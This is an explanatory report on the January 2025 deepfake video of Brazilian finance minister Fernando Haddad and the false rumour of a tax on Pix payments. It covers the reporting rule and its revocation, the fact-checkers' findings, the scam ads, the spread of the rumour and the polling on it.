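# The AI-faked video of Fernando Haddad and Brazil's Pix tax rumour, January 2025

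## The reporting rule, the rumour and the government's reversal

On 9 January 2025 the Brazilian government demanded that Facebook remove a deepfake video that used AI to make the finance minister, Fernando Haddad, appear to announce a plan to "tax everything". The video made him seem to confirm a false rumour that Brazil would tax Pix, its instant payment system. On 15 January the government withdrew the tax-reporting rule behind the rumour.

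Brazil's Central Bank has run Pix since November 2020. A payer enters the recipient's key, which can be a phone number, email address or taxpayer number, and the money arrives within seconds at any hour. Transfers between individuals are free, as Haddad noted in a memorandum to the president (Ministério da Fazenda, *EM nº 00007/2025 MF*, 2025). By 2024 Pix had overtaken cash. *Fake news e a polêmica da taxação do Pix no Brasil* (Borges, 2026) cites a Central Bank survey from that year in which 76.4% of people used Pix and 46% used it more often than any other means of payment.

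Haddad was then finance minister under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva; Jornal de Brasília's *Haddad diz que Flávio quer privatizar o Pix* (2026) describes him as a former minister. The federal tax authority, Receita Federal, is part of the Finance Ministry, so the public could easily attribute its rules to him, even though its head, Robinson Barreirinhas, signed the reporting rule.

### What the rule required

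Receita Federal published Normative Instruction 2,219, the reporting rule, on 18 September 2024, and the new duties began on 1 January 2025. CRCMA (2024), the accountants' council of the state of Maranhão, reprinted the full text. The rule covers the e-Financeira, an electronic return that financial institutions file about their customers, who file nothing themselves. Institutions had to send the return by the last working day of August for the first half of the year and by the last working day of February for the second. For each customer, they had to report the monthly totals entering and leaving the account if either total exceeded R$5,000 (reais) for an individual or R$15,000 for a company.

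Banks had sent such totals for years, at lower thresholds of R$2,000 for individuals and R$6,000 for companies. Receita Federal's *e-Financeira e movimentações via PIX, contas e cartões de crédito* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the tax authority, explains that the new rule let banks stop sending monthly totals for customers who moved smaller sums but extended the requirement to payment institutions. These included fintechs that offer accounts through an app and companies that supply card machines. Haddad said that fintechs had already been reporting voluntarily.

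Article 11 of the rule barred institutions from including anything that would identify where money came from or went. The return also did not show the date, purpose or type of any individual transaction. It combined Pix payments, ordinary bank transfers and cash deposits in the same monthly total. Article 24 mentioned the system that settles Pix payments in a list of what card-machine companies had to add together, but Receita Federal later explained that Pix was only an example and that the companies would report one combined figure.

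In the same questions and answers, Receita Federal wrote that Brazil's state governments had been monitoring Pix since the previous year in far more detail than it did itself, which did little to calm people who felt watched. Congresso em Foco traces the duty to report Pix movements to a 2022 decision by the council that coordinates state tax policy. The states' monitoring was unrelated to the new rule, and revoking the rule did not affect it.

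### What it meant for a street vendor

A street vendor selling pastries might receive R$6,000 a month by Pix in a fintech account. Because that total is above R$5,000, the fintech would have sent Receita Federal the vendor's name, taxpayer number, address and account number in August 2025. It would also have sent the total received in each month from January to June, R$6,000, and the total spent in each month. Receita Federal would not have learned that the money came by Pix, or that it came from, say, 400 customers paying R$15 each. A traditional bank would already have been reporting the same total under the old threshold.

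The transfers themselves are not taxed. One version of the rumour claimed that everyone who moved more than R$5,000 would pay income tax at 27.5%, which would come to R$1,650 a month on the vendor's total takings. Income tax applies to earnings, not receipts, and the rule did not change that. If ingredients, gas and packaging cost R$3,500, the vendor has earned R$2,500. Receita Federal, which used a pastry seller as one of its own examples, said it knows that the money people move always exceeds their taxable income and that it audits nobody at that level. On 21 January, after the rule had been withdrawn, Estadão (2025) was still fact-checking the claim that self-employed workers would pay tax on their gross takings.

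The vendor may have reason to worry, though, if they have never declared any income. If they receive R$72,000 a year and file an empty tax return, or none at all, a tax authority can find the mismatch by comparing two databases. After the revocation, Receita Federal insisted that money moving through an account is not income and that it cannot issue an automatic tax bill from these totals. In the same answers, it confirmed that it had used such data for years to manage risk and identify undeclared income. Tribuna de Minas reported the statement as a promise not to use the data to find undeclared income, which goes further than anything Receita Federal wrote.

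Tax lawyers thought the likely targets had somewhat larger incomes. Rocha (2025), in *Pix*, a column for the news site UOL, quotes André Novaski of the law firm Demarest on a restaurant that takes R$20,000 or R$30,000 a month by Pix, treats it like cash and does not declare it. Such a business could face a tax assessment, as could a landlord who hides rent. Novaski stressed that both already owed the tax and that the government was closing a gap. Receita Federal recommended that small traders with undeclared income register as individual micro-entrepreneurs, a simplified status for the self-employed, and said it aimed to help people comply, not to punish them. Still, someone who had lived outside the tax system could reasonably fear the rule without believing the rumour, because it made them more likely to have to pay tax they already owed. The rumour presented that risk as a certain new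 tax.

### From 1 to 16 January 2025

The rule had been public for more than three months when it took effect. Souto and Correia (2025) give the main dates in *Notícias falsas provocam recuo do governo sobre Pix*, written for the newspaper Correio Braziliense, and other reports cover the days between.

- 1 January: the new reporting duties took effect.
- 4 January: Receita Federal publicised the rule and a wave of false claims followed. Some posts announced a tax on Pix, others the 27.5% charge, others a plan by Lula's Workers' Party to make carrying cash a crime.
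- 7 January: Receita Federal issued a note, which MundoCoop (2025) quotes, denying that the rule raised any tax.
- 9 January: the AGU, the office that represents the federal government in legal matters, demanded the removal of the Haddad deepfake. Haddad recorded a genuine video denying the tax. Receita Federal warned of criminals who were sending out bills for a fictitious Pix tax and threatening to block the taxpayer numbers of people who did not pay, according to O Popular's *Receita Federal emite alerta contra golpe de falso imposto sobre Pix*.
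- 10 January: Lula published a video of himself sending R$1,013 by Pix to a fundraising campaign for the stadium of Corinthians, his football club. Reports were coming in of shopkeepers who refused Pix, and of small traders who split their receipts between several taxpayer numbers.
- 13 January: Barreirinhas said in a radio interview that self-employed workers were not the focus of the monitoring, as Jornal Panorama Minas reported.
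- 14 January: opposition deputies called for Lula's impeachment, or "impixment".
- 15 January: after a meeting with Lula, Haddad and the head of the AGU, Jorge Messias, Barreirinhas announced the revocation.
- 16 January: Lula issued Provisional Measure 1,288 on Pix.

By this account the false claims were already five days old when the government acted against the deepfake.

### Why the government gave way

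On 15 January, Barreirinhas gave two reasons for the reversal. He wanted to take away what had become a weapon for criminals, and to keep the dispute over the rule from harming the debate in Congress on the coming provisional measure. Haddad denied that the government had given in to fake news, but conceded that the damage was done and blamed it partly on a senator and a federal deputy, whom he did not name.

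The opposition celebrated. Senator Jorge Seif took the revocation as proof that the critics had been right, writing, "If it was a lie, why revoke it?" The argument is weak, because a government can drop a harmless rule when the belief that it does harm is causing too much damage, and by then fraudsters were collecting a tax that did not exist. But it was much harder to answer politically, because ministers had defended the rule for more than a week before abandoning it, and they then promised a law against a tax that Receita Federal had been calling unconstitutional.

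Better support for the critics came some weeks later, when the journalist Cedê Silva published an internal memorandum that tax auditors had sent to Barreirinhas on 10 September 2024, a week before he signed the rule. The auditors wrote that a main purpose of the new data was to check it against declared income, and complained that digital accounts let large sums circulate without the tax administration's knowledge. The opposition deputy Nikolas Ferreira, whose video against the rule had gone viral in January, pointed out that the memorandum did not mention crime or money laundering, though the government had stressed the fight against both in public. Receita Federal's questions and answers, for instance, had defended the R$5,000 threshold with the case of a gang that opens 17 fintech accounts and moves more than R$1 million a year through them.

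The memorandum supports part of the opposition's argument. Receita Federal did want the rule to help it find undeclared income, and more revenue would presumably have followed. But the auditors announced no tax on Pix transfers, though they did not expressly rule one out. Receita Federal had also made its purpose public when the rule came out in September 2024, listing the fight against tax evasion among the rule's aims in a note that CRCMA printed above the text. The government's failure was to play down this purpose in January, when it would have been the truthful answer to informal workers' questions.

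### What came after the rule

Banks still had to report on accounts after the revocation. *Instrução Normativa RFB nº 2.247, de 15 de janeiro de 2025* (2025), published in the federal gazette, the Diário Oficial da União, cancelled the rule and restored the instructions it had replaced, including the 2015 one that governed the e-Financeira. Banks returned to the earlier reporting thresholds of R$2,000 and R$6,000, and fintechs no longer had to report. A bank customer who moved R$3,000 a month, whom the rule had exempted, was again subject to reporting. Receita Federal never received any data under the rule because the first returns were not due until August.

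A provisional measure has the force of law as soon as the president issues it, but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. *Medida Provisória nº 1.288, de 16 de janeiro de 2025* (2025), published in the Diário Oficial da União, has five articles. Article 2 made it an abusive practice under consumer law for a shop to charge more for an immediate Pix payment, and treated such payments as equivalent to cash. Article 3 declared that no tax of any kind applies to the use of Pix. Article 4 made the Central Bank responsible for protecting users' privacy. In the accompanying memorandum, Haddad justified the measure's urgency by citing the abusive surcharges that had appeared during January, and did not mention the rumour.

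The measure expired on 2 June 2025, according to a formal notice on the same page of the Diário Oficial da União as *Resolução nº 12, de 2025* (2025). Neither house of Congress had considered it, as Senator Carlos Portinho noted when proposing a bill to make federal bodies accept Pix (Portinho (2025), in *PL 4526/2025*). The explicit statutory ban on taxing Pix had lasted less than five months, and no tax followed when it ended.

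Fintechs came back under the reporting duty in August 2025. On 28 August, police, prosecutors and tax officials launched Operation Carbono Oculto against a fuel-adulteration scheme linked to the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a criminal organisation that had laundered money through fintechs because they were harder to trace than banks. Receita Federal published Normative Instruction 2,278 the next day. Its four articles (Diário Oficial da União, 2025) set no new thresholds. They place payment institutions under the same e-Financeira duties as banks, so the 2015 instruction and its lower limits apply. The pastry vendor's fintech must now report the R$6,000. It must also report the monthly totals of a vendor who takes R$2,500, which the January rule would have left out.

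*Receita Federal enquadra fintechs* (Gonçalves and Gouveia, 2025) reported that Receita Federal blamed a "regulatory vacuum" for criminals' use of fintechs and recalled that disinformation had forced it to retreat in January. Lula went further, saying it was now proven that a deputy who had campaigned against the rule, evidently Ferreira, had been defending organised crime. Ferreira called this despicable and promised to sue. The dates give Lula's accusation little support. The first returns under the revoked rule would have been due on 29 August, the day after the operation, so the retreat is unlikely to have deprived investigators of data they could have used to prepare it. The Brazilian fintech association supported the new instruction and called it long overdue.

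People then applied the rumour to the new text. On 14 January 2026 (RegFollower, 2026), Receita Federal again had to deny that it was monitoring Pix to tax it. The full statement, which Itabira Online reprinted, is angrier in tone than the notes of a year earlier. In it, the agency accuses those who spread the claim of serving organised crime and earning money from the clicks. It also points to a change that favoured the people the rumour frightened most. From that month, anyone earning up to R$5,000 a month paid no income tax, and those earning up to R$7,350 paid less. In November 2026, *Boato sobre taxa do Pix em 2027 volta a circular* (Yuge, 2026) reported that the claim was circulating again, now with 2027 as the year of the tax, and that criminals were sending false demands for payment by text message and WhatsApp.

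## The fake videos of Haddad and what fact-checkers found

In the 9 January video, Haddad appears to say that the government plans to "tax everything". He then lists taxes on pet dogs and betting, and a "prenatal" tax for pregnant women, according to Souto and Correia, who give the fullest account of the fake words. A Brazilian Report newsletter from the following week, *Can a finance minister also be a presidential hopeful?*, described the prenatal charge as a tax on unborn babies.

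Of the three taxes, only the one on betting had a real counterpart. In *Como a onda de memes expõe a estratégia econômica de Haddad*, written for the news site Nexo, Roubicek (2024) noted that Haddad's ministry had pushed to tax and regulate online sports betting. The AGU's complaint concerned only pets and prenatal care, according to a summary by Grupo JML (2025). A list that mixes an existing tax with two absurd ones is harder to dismiss than pure invention, though it is unclear whether the maker intended this.

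The AGU sent its demand to Facebook, where the video was circulating. The Indian news site ThePrint, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reported that the video was posted on Thursday 9 January, the day of the demand. That date may be unreliable, because the same article described the prenatal tax as a tax on "prenatal animals" and treated two separate AGU demands to Meta, Facebook's owner, as one.

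It is not known who made the video, which account posted it, what real footage it was made from or how many people saw it. The AGU presumably knew the account, since it had to tell Facebook what to delete, but the press reports did not name the account. According to The Brazilian Report, Meta then removed the video, which would also have removed the post's view count and comments.

### Did the video mention Pix?

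The fake video of Haddad probably did not mention Pix, since none of the accounts that list the video's contents includes it. The Brazilian Report covered the Pix rumour and the "tax everything" deepfake in the same newsletter, but as separate items.

Congresso em Foco, by contrast, wrote that AI videos of Haddad announcing unpopular measures, such as a tax on Pix or on pets and old vehicles, had spread on Meta's platforms. Read literally, this means at least one deepfake showed him announcing a Pix tax. But the article described no particular video and was mainly about Meta's new rules on hate speech.

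Congresso em Foco may well have taken several false stories from the same week and attributed all of them to AI videos, which could explain why the two accounts differ. A list of headlines on the financial news site BP Money has separate stories on the AI video in which Haddad "will tax everything", false claims about Pix, and a fictitious pollution charge for old vehicles. The charge was supposedly 1% of the vehicle's value in the Fipe table, Brazil's standard guide to used-car prices. Only the summary of the first story mentions AI.

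No source identifies a specific video in which Haddad announces a tax on Pix, though a separate deepfake of this kind may still have existed. Fraud ads of that period used AI-altered images of political leaders, according to a legal notice on the government website gov.br. In July 2025 the AGU (2025) asked Facebook to remove two AI videos about Pix. They showed the Central Bank's president, Gabriel Galípolo, and one of its directors, Paulo Picchetti, telling Pix users that they were owed money for a data leak. But those videos were about compensation, not a tax, and came six months after the rumour.

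The 9 January video could therefore support the rumour only by implication. Someone who had already heard that Pix payments would be taxed could easily take "everything" to include them.

### The signs of manipulation

The AGU called the video a fake because it had abrupt cuts, noticeable changes in lip movement, and discrepancies in the timbre of the voice. It described these flaws as typical of content forged with generative AI.

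The maker starts with the voice, using a cloning program that converts a sample of someone's speech into numbers representing how they sound, then uses those numbers to generate new speech from typed text. Timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell apart two people speaking at the same pitch and volume, depends largely on the shape of the throat and mouth, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. If the sample is short or noisy, the program fills the gaps with patterns from other speakers in its training data, and the result can sound more like a close relative than the person. The cloned voice may also lack the echo of the room on screen.

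A common kind of lip-sync program takes real footage, blanks out the lower half of the face in each frame and draws a new mouth to match the new sound. Mistakes are easiest to see on consonants that require closed lips, such as p, b and m. The Portuguese words "imposto" (tax), "pré-natal" and "bets" all contain at least one of these. If the drawn mouth stays slightly open on a p, a viewer may sense that something is wrong without knowing why.

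The maker cuts the video because the invented speech is usually shorter than the original, and because lip-syncing often fails when the speaker turns away or raises a hand to their face. The maker removes those parts and joins the rest.

The maker of the Haddad video may not have taken all these steps. Souto and Correia mention only an altered voice. A cloned voice laid over untouched footage would also not match the lip movements, so the AGU's phrase about lip movement could describe either method.

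Signs like these justify suspicion but do not prove that a video is fake. People who post political clips often cut them abruptly. Heavy compression blurs mouths and makes voices sound thin, and a poor connection can put sound and picture out of sync. A genuine video that has been copied several times can show all three signs. Their absence does not prove that a video is real either, because a good deepfake may show none of them. The AGU was also not neutral, because it represents the government whose minister the video mocked.

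The original footage is much stronger evidence. In the July 2025 case, the Central Bank gave the AGU links to the recordings that the forgers had probably used. Galípolo had been speaking to a Senate committee about monetary policy on 22 April, and Picchetti had appeared in a Central Bank broadcast about the effects of climate. Anyone can compare the two versions and see the same man in the same setting saying different words. Neither Grupo JML's summary of the January notification nor Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General adopted order requiring Facebook to remove deepfake content* (2025) mentions such a comparison.

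Fact-checkers can also ask a laboratory for help. Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026) describes how journalists at the news agency AFP sent a video of a supposed explosion in the port of Haifa to Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas. Witness, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, put them in touch. The accounts of the Haddad video do not indicate that a laboratory examined it.

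### What the fact-checkers concluded

On 10 January, the day after the AGU's demand, the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos rated as false the claim that a video showed Haddad saying the government planned to tax everything. The entry in CIMPLE Explorer (2025), a database of fact-checks developed at the research institute EURECOM, gives the claim, the date and the rating but not the reasoning. It also lists terms that software apparently picked out of the article. These include "timbre", so Aos Fatos may have discussed the voice, but they also include the singer David Byrne, which makes the list a poor guide to the argument.

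A fact-check published by O Popular shows how fact-checkers can reach such a verdict. It examined another Brazilian fake, a recording in which a voice like that of the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes promised to ban certain evangelical phrases. The fact-checkers first searched for reports that Moraes had said this and found none. They then consulted Pedro Burgos, an AI specialist, who pointed out that the voice did not always mark the ends of sentences, a common fault in generated audio.

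The first of those steps alone would have cast serious doubt on the Haddad video. A finance minister announcing a tax on pregnancy would have been front-page news across Brazil. The lack of such coverage is better evidence that the words were false than anything about the lip movements, though it does not show how the video was made.

Fact-checkers also rejected related claims. On 9 January, a day before its verdict on the video, Aos Fatos rejected the claim that Receita Federal would tax Pix transfers above R$5,000, according to CIMPLE Explorer. Estadão Verifica, the fact-checking desk of the newspaper Estadão, rejected the claim that the government was considering a tax on dogs and cats; the CIMPLE Explorer entry is undated. The pet tax was therefore also a separate rumour. The maker of the deepfake may have borrowed it, or the rumour may have started with the video.

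Another fake came two weeks after the government withdrew the reporting rule. On 29 January UOL Confere, UOL's fact-checking service, exposed an AI-made interview in which Haddad says he likes taxing the poor. The fake Haddad says that 98% of Brazilians are poor and only 2% are millionaires, so taxing all the poor would bring in more than taxing all the rich. The quotation in CIMPLE Explorer does not mention Pix. Haddad's reputation for taxing everything still gave people material for fakes after the dispute over the rule had ended.

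### Was it satire?

That reputation was older than the Pix rumour. In April 2023, according to CIMPLE Explorer, UOL Confere rejected a claim that Haddad would tax OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and the Brazilians who post there. The jokes became a craze in July 2024. Roubicek collected nicknames such as "Taxadd", "Margaret Taxxer" and "Zé do Taxão", the last a pun on Zé do Caixão, a Brazilian horror-film character.

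The memes mocked real policies, mainly a 20% tax on imported purchases of up to US$50, which Lula had signed into law in late June. Many Brazilians made such purchases on sites such as Shein, and they had previously been exempt. Haddad had also relied mostly on higher revenue to close the budget deficit, though he said he was correcting distortions and not raising the overall tax burden. Ursula Peres, a public finance researcher at the University of São Paulo, told Roubicek that nobody on the left or the right likes paying tax, and the jokes spread among Lula's supporters too. The communications secretary of Lula's party predicted that the label would not stick.

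Someone could defend the 9 January video as satire by pointing to this history. A tax on pet dogs followed by a tax on pregnancy looks like an extension of the Taxadd joke, which many viewers would have recognised. The maker may have intended it only as a joke.

People can laugh at the "Margaret Taxxer" meme without believing anything, but the deepfake used Haddad's own face and an imitation of his voice, so a viewer who did not know it was fake would hear a minister announcing policy. Some people found the pet tax plausible enough that Estadão Verifica had to deny it. It is unknown whether the original post carried a caption or label showing that it was a joke, and without that or the identity of the account, nobody can tell what the maker intended. The AGU's fallback request, a label identifying the video as AI-generated, would at least have let people who wanted the joke still enjoy it.

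Brazilian electoral law has faced the same problem. The Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes from the 2024 municipal campaigns. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) describes a deepfake that Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted of himself dancing. The video broke the rule, although it was an obvious self-parody. In August 2026 the court ordered the removal of a deepfake showing the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro with the banker Daniel Vorcaro. It did so even though the profile that had posted the deepfake was called "Brasil Sátira do Poder" ("Brazil Satire of Power"), according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). However, these were election rules, and no campaign was under way in January 2025.

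### How typical the case was

When the video appeared, Brazilian fact-checkers still encountered political deepfakes fairly rarely. Data Privacy Brasil found harmful ones during the 2024 elections, but their spread and impact were limited. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa counted 39 AI-made fakes in 2024, or 4.6% of everything it checked that year, and 159 in 2025, or 25%. Those percentages imply that Lupa checked fewer claims in 2025, roughly 640 against 850, so the increase did not come from checking more claims.

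The purpose of the fakes also changed. In 2024 people mainly used AI for scams, such as deepfakes of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites. The share with an ideological slant rose from 33% that year (about 13 cases) to almost 45% in 2025 (about 70). Haddad was a target of both kinds. In October 2024 criminals used a deepfake of him to offer help in recovering forgotten bank deposits, then sent victims to a fake government website that took their personal data and a fee, according to OECD's *Deepfake Scam Targets Brazilian Finance Minister* (2024). The "tax everything" video followed less than three months later and was an early example of the ideological fakes Lupa saw throughout 2025. The most frequent targets that year were Lula, with 36 fakes, former president Jair Bolsonaro, with 33, and Moraes, with 30.

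The rise continued worldwide in 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports a second Lupa study, based on fact-checks in at least ten languages indexed by Google's Fact Check Explorer. The study found 160 fact-checks of AI fakes in 2023, 578 in 2025 and 205 by March 2026, a pace of more than 800 a year. Yet it found only 111 in Portuguese over the whole period, fewer than Lupa's Brazilian study had counted in 2025 alone. The totals depend on where the researchers look and what fact-checkers choose to examine. A fake that reached a few hundred people also counts the same as one that reached millions.

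## How far the rumour spread and what it changed

Estimates of how many people the rumour reached differ by a factor of more than ten. *How Disinformation Is Undermining Trust In Brazil's Most Used Digital Public Infrastructure* (Luciano and Fleck, 2025) puts the number of Brazilians affected by disinformation about the reporting rule between 7 and 14 January at over 9.4 million. It also cites a poll in which 87% of Brazilians had come across it, which would mean well over 100 million adults. The lower figure may cover only people who posted or reacted online, but Luciano and Fleck do not explain where it comes from.

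### Messages, posts and political ads

The monitoring company Palver found more than 18,000 unique messages about the subject in 2,200 Portuguese-language WhatsApp and Telegram groups, or only about eight per group. But if "unique" means that Palver counted identical texts once, the figure does not show how often people forwarded each message. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so a company can read only the groups it has joined. Those tend to be open groups, often political ones, so warnings shared in family chats would not appear in the count. Some of the 18,000 messages may have been denials. The geographical spread is clearer, as the story reached all 67 of Brazil's telephone area codes, according to Luciano and Fleck.

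The Democracia em Xeque Institute analysed 1,793 posts from the open platforms Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Right-wing and progressive profiles posted about equally often, with 855 and 846 posts respectively, but the right-wing profiles drew most of the interactions on every platform.

The institute's figures show who was posting but not whether the posts were true. A right-wing profile could have attacked the rule as surveillance without mentioning a tax, and a progressive one could have repeated the rumour to deny it. An interaction can also be an angry comment from someone who disagrees with the post.

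Ad spending does not explain the opposition's advantage. Using information from Meta, BBC News Brasil found that opposition politicians, former candidates and a regional branch of the Novo party spent at least R$18,000 (about US$3,000) on ads spreading disinformation about the rule. Government officials and supporters spent an estimated R$21,000 on ads explaining it. Luciano and Fleck note that the government side's ads came late and attracted less engagement. Both sums are small for a country of more than 200 million people, so the rumour probably spread mostly without paid promotion.

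### Nikolas Ferreira's video

The most widely viewed item in the affair was a genuine video, published by Ferreira on 14 January, that attacked the rule. He conceded that "PIX will not be taxed" but added, "I don't doubt that it could be." He warned that Lula's government would monitor people's spending and treat workers like major tax evaders. eNCA's *In Brazil, disinformation deals Lula a bruising defeat* (2025) reported that the video had passed 300 million views within days, and Luciano and Fleck later put the total above 310 million.

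That is more views than Brazil has inhabitants. Instagram counts a view each time a video plays, including repeat plays and videos that start as someone scrolls past. Someone who saw the video on Instagram and on another platform would add to both totals. The video reached about 100 million people if each viewer accounted for three views on average, or about 50 million if each accounted for six. The total isn't enough to determine which estimate is closer, but even 50 million would be a very large audience for a deputy talking about a tax-reporting rule.

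In his video, Ferreira denied the rumour, then immediately gave viewers a reason to distrust the denial. Fact-checkers could refute the claim that Pix users would pay 27.5%, but not a suspicion about what a government might do later. Ferreira's warning about monitoring was partly right but misleading about spending, because monthly totals would not have shown what anybody bought. Pereira and Portas (2026), in *Performance política e plataformas digitais*, study the video as an example of how disinformation fits Ferreira's strategy. The term "disinformation" suits his hint of a future tax better than it suits his literal statement about the rule.

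The government revoked the rule the next day, reportedly mainly because of Ferreira's video. The timing supports this, but shopkeepers had been refusing Pix since at least 10 January, so ministers were already under pressure. eNCA cites local media reports that a marketing expert from Bolsonaro's 2022 presidential campaign helped plan the opposition's response and chose Ferreira to lead it. André Eler of the consultancy Bites blamed the government for reacting too slowly, which let the opposition exploit a fear that "this is a tax-loving government". The "Taxadd" jokes had been reinforcing that fear for months. Ferreira gained from the episode, overtaking Lula in Instagram followers.

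### What people believed

The polling company Quaest interviewed 1,200 people and published the results on 17 January. The percentages circulated widely, but news reports differ on which group some of them describe. Luciano and Fleck report the 67% who believed in the tax as a share of all Brazilians, whereas eNCA reports it as a share of those who had heard the claim.

| Finding | Reported figure | Share of whom | Share of all 1,200 |
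|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard the claim | 87% | All respondents | 87% |
| Believed it | 67% | All respondents (Luciano and Fleck) or those who had heard it (eNCA) | 67% or 58% |
| Learned of the government's denial | 68% | Those who had heard the claim | 59% |
| Knew about the revocation | 55% | Probably all respondents | 55% |

Either way, more than half of the respondents believed the claim. A sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, too small to change that.

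The exact wording of the question matters more, and neither account quotes it. eNCA reported that people had heard the government would tax Pix payments, while Luciano and Fleck write of exposure to misinformation about Pix, which could include many other stories. "Believed" is also ambiguous, because it could cover a prediction as well as acceptance of the false claim. Someone who understood that the rule contained no tax, but agreed with Ferreira that one might follow, could honestly have told Quaest that they expected the government to tax Pix.

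The denials also seem to have persuaded few people. If 67% of those who had heard the claim believed it, and 68% of them knew about the denial, at least 35% must have done both. The overlap is larger if the 67% refers to all respondents. However, Quaest may have asked whether people believed the claim when they first heard it, in which case some could have changed their minds after learning of the denial.

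Since Quaest asked about the revocation, it must have done at least some of the interviews between 15 and 17 January. By then people had been exposed to more than a week of rumours, Ferreira's video and the government's retreat, which may have convinced some that the government had something to hide. Without a similar poll from early January, it is impossible to tell when belief in the tax became widespread.

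Quaest asked about the Pix affair again in a larger survey, interviewing 4,500 people face to face from 23 to 26 January. Congresso em Foco's *Maioria acha que governo errou na polêmica sobre o Pix, diz Quaest* reports that 66% thought the government had got more wrong than right, while 19% thought the opposite. The 66% could include people who disliked the rule, disliked the retreat or thought ministers had explained themselves badly. When Quaest asked an open question about the most negative news people had heard about the government, 11% named Pix, more than named any other subject.

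The same survey found that approval of the government had fallen from 52% in December to 47%, while disapproval had risen from 47% to 49%, overtaking approval for the first time in Quaest's polling. But Brasil de Fato (2025) notes that food prices had also hurt the government's image. The Pix affair probably contributed to the fall, though the polls do not separate its effect from that of food prices.

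### Fewer Pix payments

The rumour may also have led people to use Pix less. Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that Brazilians made 1.25 billion Pix payments from 4 to 10 January, down 10.9%, the largest fall since the system began. The article does not give the comparison period, but if it was also a week, there were about 22 million fewer payments a day. The fall began just as the false claims did, but the Central Bank denied that the claims had caused it.

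The season could also explain the fall in Pix payments in January 2025. Brazilian employers pay the last part of an extra month's salary by 20 December, and people spend much of it on Christmas, so payments would fall in January even without the rumour. Comparing January 2025 with January 2024 would remove the seasonal effect, but Pix was still growing quickly, so payments could be well above the previous year's level and still be lower than they would have been without the rumour.

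A fairer test is whether payments fell more than they usually do in January. Luciano and Fleck describe the drop as the largest for the first half of January since Pix began, which suggests that the season wasn't the only cause. But Pix had been through only four earlier Januaries, and in the first it was so new that a rush of users could have hidden any seasonal dip. The dip becomes easier to see as growth slows. The record fall in 2025 is consistent with the rumour frightening people, but it could also have happened because the system was maturing.

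Traders' accounts make it likely that the rumour played some part. A peanut vendor quoted by Luciano and Fleck used to take up to R$800 a day through Pix but was now taking R$150, because customers preferred cash even after the revocation. That drop of more than 80% was far larger than the national one, so the vendor's experience was not typical. The vendor's total sales may also have fallen by less, since customers were still buying with cash. Some people went back to cash because they feared monitoring rather than a tax. One shopper in Rio de Janeiro said, "We are being watched, especially our money." The payment totals do not separate these people from those who feared a tax.

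### The fraud ads

NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, looked for people making money from the confusion. Its researchers tested search terms in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, until they found terms that turned up fraudulent ads about financial policies. They selected ads that were active between 10 and 21 January and recorded what each one promoted, whether it used AI and whether the advertiser was posing as an official body. The *Ação Civil Pública*, a lawsuit the Advocacia-Geral da União (AGU) later filed over the ads, quotes this account of the method.

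The researchers found 1,770 ads. *More than 1,700 fake ads about Pix and Amounts Receivable circulated* (Campos da Silva, 2025) reports that 151 advertisers paid for them and directed users to 85 fake websites, although the passage from the study in the lawsuit gives 87 websites. Of the ads, 718 came from pages that posed as the federal government, using names such as "Governo do Brasil" or official logos.

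Most of these ads (1,446, or 81.7%) promoted Valores a Receber, a real Central Bank service for recovering money forgotten in bank accounts, rather than spreading the Pix tax rumour. The fraudsters told people that the government owed them money, which is close to the opposite of the rumour, and promised to release it if they first paid a fee. Criminals had already used this offer in the Haddad deepfake of October 2024, before most Brazilians had heard of the reporting rule, and the news about Pix gave them a new pretext for it.

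Campos da Silva writes that most of the ads used AI and that some contained deepfakes of politicians, including Haddad and Ferreira, but gives no exact share and no count for either man. NetLab's *Government cites Pix controversy and asks Supreme Court to require platforms* (2025) adds Lula to the list. The fraudsters faked both the minister who defended the rule and the deputy who led the attack on it, presumably because each had followers who trusted him. The 1,770 ads may contain far fewer separate videos, because an advertiser can run the same clip many times.

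The number of ads rose after the government withdrew the rule, from 752 in the period from 10 to 15 January to 1,018 from 16 to 21 January, according to NetLab's *Attempted scams and fraud increase by 35.4% in January* (2025). Agência Brasil's *Meta networks are a breeding ground for online scams, study shows* (2025) presents this rise as evidence that the revocation failed to curb disinformation in ads, though withdrawing a tax-reporting rule was unlikely to stop criminals who were offering forgotten bank deposits.

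Part of the increase may also come from the way the Ad Library works. *Atingidos pelas redes sociais* (Santini, Salles and colleagues, 2025), a book of NetLab's research on online advertising, explains that the library shows ads without a political label only while they are running. If the team collected some ads towards the end of the period, it would have missed those that had already stopped, making the first six days look quieter than they were. Without a count from before 10 January, it is unclear how many such ads ran in an ordinary week.

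The library gives no figures for reach or spending on ads without a political label, but an earlier NetLab study allows a rough estimate. In July 2023 the laboratory found 688 labelled fraud ads about a federal debt-relief programme, which users had seen up to 1.8 million times. At that rate, 1,770 ads would produce about 4.6 million views, a small fraction of what Ferreira's video received. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, since the debt-relief ads promoted a different scam and came from different advertisers.

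### Can anyone isolate the effect of the 9 January video?

None of these measurements separates the effect of the 9 January video from that of the wider rumour, but the dates limit how much of the fall in Pix payments the video could explain. The rumour was already days old when the government acted against the video on 9 January, and only two of the seven days in which payments fell by 10.9% came on or after that date. The video could explain most of the fall only if payments had stayed near normal until 8 January and then dropped sharply, which daily figures would show.

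The deepfake's influence is harder to trace after 9 January. By the time Quaest had finished its first poll, a respondent who had seen the deepfake could also have seen Lula's video, Ferreira's video, a scam message and several news reports. Asking people whether they had seen the deepfake would have helped only a little, because those who already distrusted Haddad were probably more likely to come across it and might have believed in the tax anyway.

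NetLab's findings don't show how far the 9 January video spread, because the Haddad deepfakes in its sample were paid advertisements meant to steal money. The 9 January video mocked the minister and, as far as anyone has reported, sold nothing. Counting them together would make political deepfakes look much more common than the evidence supports.

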